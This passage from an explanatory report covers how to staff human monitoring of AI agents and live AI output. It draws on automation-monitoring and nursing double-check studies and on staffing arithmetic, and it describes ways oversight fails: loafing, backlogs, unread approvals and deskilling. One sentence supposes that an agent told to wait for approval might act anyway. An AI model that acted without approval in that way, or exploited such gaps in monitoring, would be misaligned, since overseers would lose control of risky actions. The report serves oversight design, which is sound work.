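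Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, mostly students, in a simulated chemical plant. For 48 minutes, they did two other jobs while checking an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some participants were solely responsible for checking. Others believed they shared the responsibility with the person at the next desk and that only the team's result would count.

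On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of 144 decisions, and people who thought they had a partner checked 85. Those with a partner checked slightly less as time went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. Together, the two partners covered 125 decisions, 11% more than one person alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. The automation never failed, so the results measure effort, not missed errors.

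The larger study in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did include failures. People who shared the checking individually found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. But when people who shared the checking expected feedback on their own performance, they found about as many failures as people working alone, and having a partner helped.

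Whether a pair that loafs still catches more errors than one person depends on how skilled its members are. Suppose each would catch 60% of errors alone, and sharing the job cuts this by a quarter, to 45%. If they miss errors independently, together they still catch 70%, more than either would alone. But if each would catch 89% alone, the same proportional loss leaves them at 67% each and 89% together, no better than one person. Employers with skilled monitors therefore have the most reason to prevent loafing.

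Hiding the first monitor's marks from the second can help. In two experiments, Cymek had people search noisy images for a rare letter, one after another. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone and the 64% expected from two independent searchers. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about three per 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

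In the second experiment, the second person could see the first one's marks. The second person spent about 7 seconds on each image, and the first spent nearly 9. When the marks stopped without warning in the last quarter, the second person found 34% of the unmarked letters. People working alone found 36%, so seeing the marks did no clear harm. However, the participants had only one task. Cymek's earlier work found a large drop in effort when the second checker also had other jobs, as a support monitor usually would.

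### Double checks in hospitals

Independent checks are hard to keep up in a real workplace. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as their own calculation of the dose.

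The required double-checks took 6.4 minutes each and were not significantly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were about 29% lower when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. This may be because careful nurses are more likely to ask for a check, or because people check properly when they see a reason to.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes wards where nurses saw little reason to repeat the same check every shift. One said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone approving an agent's hundredth request to read a file could easily think the same way.

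In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found practical obstacles to double-checking, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse nearby. They also mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend reserving required checks for riskier situations and providing enough staff to do them.

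An AI agent might need two independent approvals to delete data or send money, and one for everything else. The software should hide the first monitor's answer until the second has decided. It should record their decisions separately and tell each monitor which planted errors they missed, because in the laboratory, individual feedback restored the benefit of having a partner.

The two monitors will sometimes disagree even when both are paying attention. Turan's three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which agent actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A simple rule is that either monitor can stop an action but both must approve it. This will block more sound actions, so it suits decisions where a delay would do much less harm than a mistake.

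The problem remains when software replaces the second person. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Gizmodo reports that those who followed a competent robot spotted fewer defects. A person who knows that an automated monitor has already approved an action may also check it less carefully.

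### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours. Someone with a 36-hour contract who spends 15% of that time on leave or training is available for 30.6 hours a week on average. Dividing the hours to cover by 30.6 and rounding up gives the minimum staff for one stream:

| People on duty | Hours to cover each week | Staff needed | Spare hours each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 168 | 6 | 15.6 |
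| Two | 336 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Three | 504 | 17 | 16.2 |

The figure for one person doesn't include anyone to cover breaks. That works for an agent that can wait, but live captions would go out unchecked a quarter of the time.

Eleven people are barely enough to keep two on duty around the clock. The calculation spreads absences evenly over the year, but people often take holidays or fall ill at the same time. If two of the 11 are away for a week and the other nine work their full hours, they provide 324 hours, 12 fewer than the team needs. Briefings add to the hours needed. If both people starting a shift arrive 15 minutes early for a briefing, at three shift changes a day, the team needs another 10.5 hours a week and a twelfth person.

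Limits on the working day could further increase the number of people needed. If a team adopted the six-hour daily limit in AIIC Italia's standards, worked five days a week and lost the same 15% of hours, it would need 7, 14 or 20 people. Each person could spend the other six paid hours of the week reviewing missed errors or preparing for new material. Limits on consecutive nights can also leave gaps in a rota that has enough total hours, so a manager should draw up rotas for several real weeks, including one in August, before choosing a crew size.

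### If that costs too much

An employer might reasonably object that an AI system isn't worth running if 17 people have to watch it. For a stream where errors do little harm, that is a good reason to use a smaller crew, or none. Where errors are serious, the employer can reduce the cost in several ways, each with a drawback.

One way to cover breaks with fewer people is to share a reliever. Suppose three streams each have one monitor, and a fourth person covers their 10-minute breaks in turn, then takes 10 minutes off. Everyone works for 30 minutes out of every 40. Covering all three streams around the clock this way takes 22 people, compared with 33 if each stream has its own pair of monitors.

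The streams no longer have a second monitor watching, and the reliever has to take over each one without having followed it. NAJIT points out that an interpreter who joins a case in progress is at a disadvantage for the same reason. Here the reliever would switch streams every 10 minutes and might spend much of each stint catching up. If two streams have an emergency at once, the monitor on one of them has to manage without help. Sharing a reliever works best when the streams are similar and usually quiet.

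Another option is to pause the AI during breaks, which lets six people cover an agent without relief staff. The agent then runs for 18 hours a day instead of 24. It also has to work slowly enough for the monitor to keep up. A monitor who needs 30 seconds per request and watches for 45 minutes in each hour can handle 90 requests an hour. If the agent sends 120 an hour, there will be 240 unanswered requests after eight hours.

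Reviewers facing such a backlog may start approving requests without reading them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails, so the software should enforce the limit automatically. Pausing slows the employer's work, and it isn't possible with a live speaker.

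Software can pass routine actions and send people only the suspicious ones, which keeps the AI running at full speed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which this filtering caught about 15% more real problems than human review of every action, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It also warns that the gain may not hold at other settings. A 1% rate produces 100 false alarms in every 10,000 sound actions, which could be too many for one monitor.

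The drawback is that nobody will see the harmful actions the software passes. Reid and colleagues also warn that overseers can gradually lose the skills they need, and people who see only flagged cases get little practice with the rest of the stream. Sending them a small random sample of passed actions would help with both problems.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check were not significantly worse than those that checked everything. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to be more dangerous than checking none, so the survey may not be evidence against selective checking. Units with more errors, or better reporting of them, may have been the ones that introduced it.

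Monitoring fewer hours may reduce staffing the most. If an agent can delete files or send payments only during 50 working hours a week, a crew of three needs five staff. That is one fewer than it takes to keep a single monitor on duty around the clock, and nobody has to work nights.

This is safe only if the software blocks the risky actions outside those hours, because an agent that is only told to wait might act anyway. Urgent jobs will be delayed, and the first monitors each morning may face a queue of overnight requests. The team also has to know in advance which actions are risky. If it misses one, the agent could make a mistake overnight, when nobody is watching.
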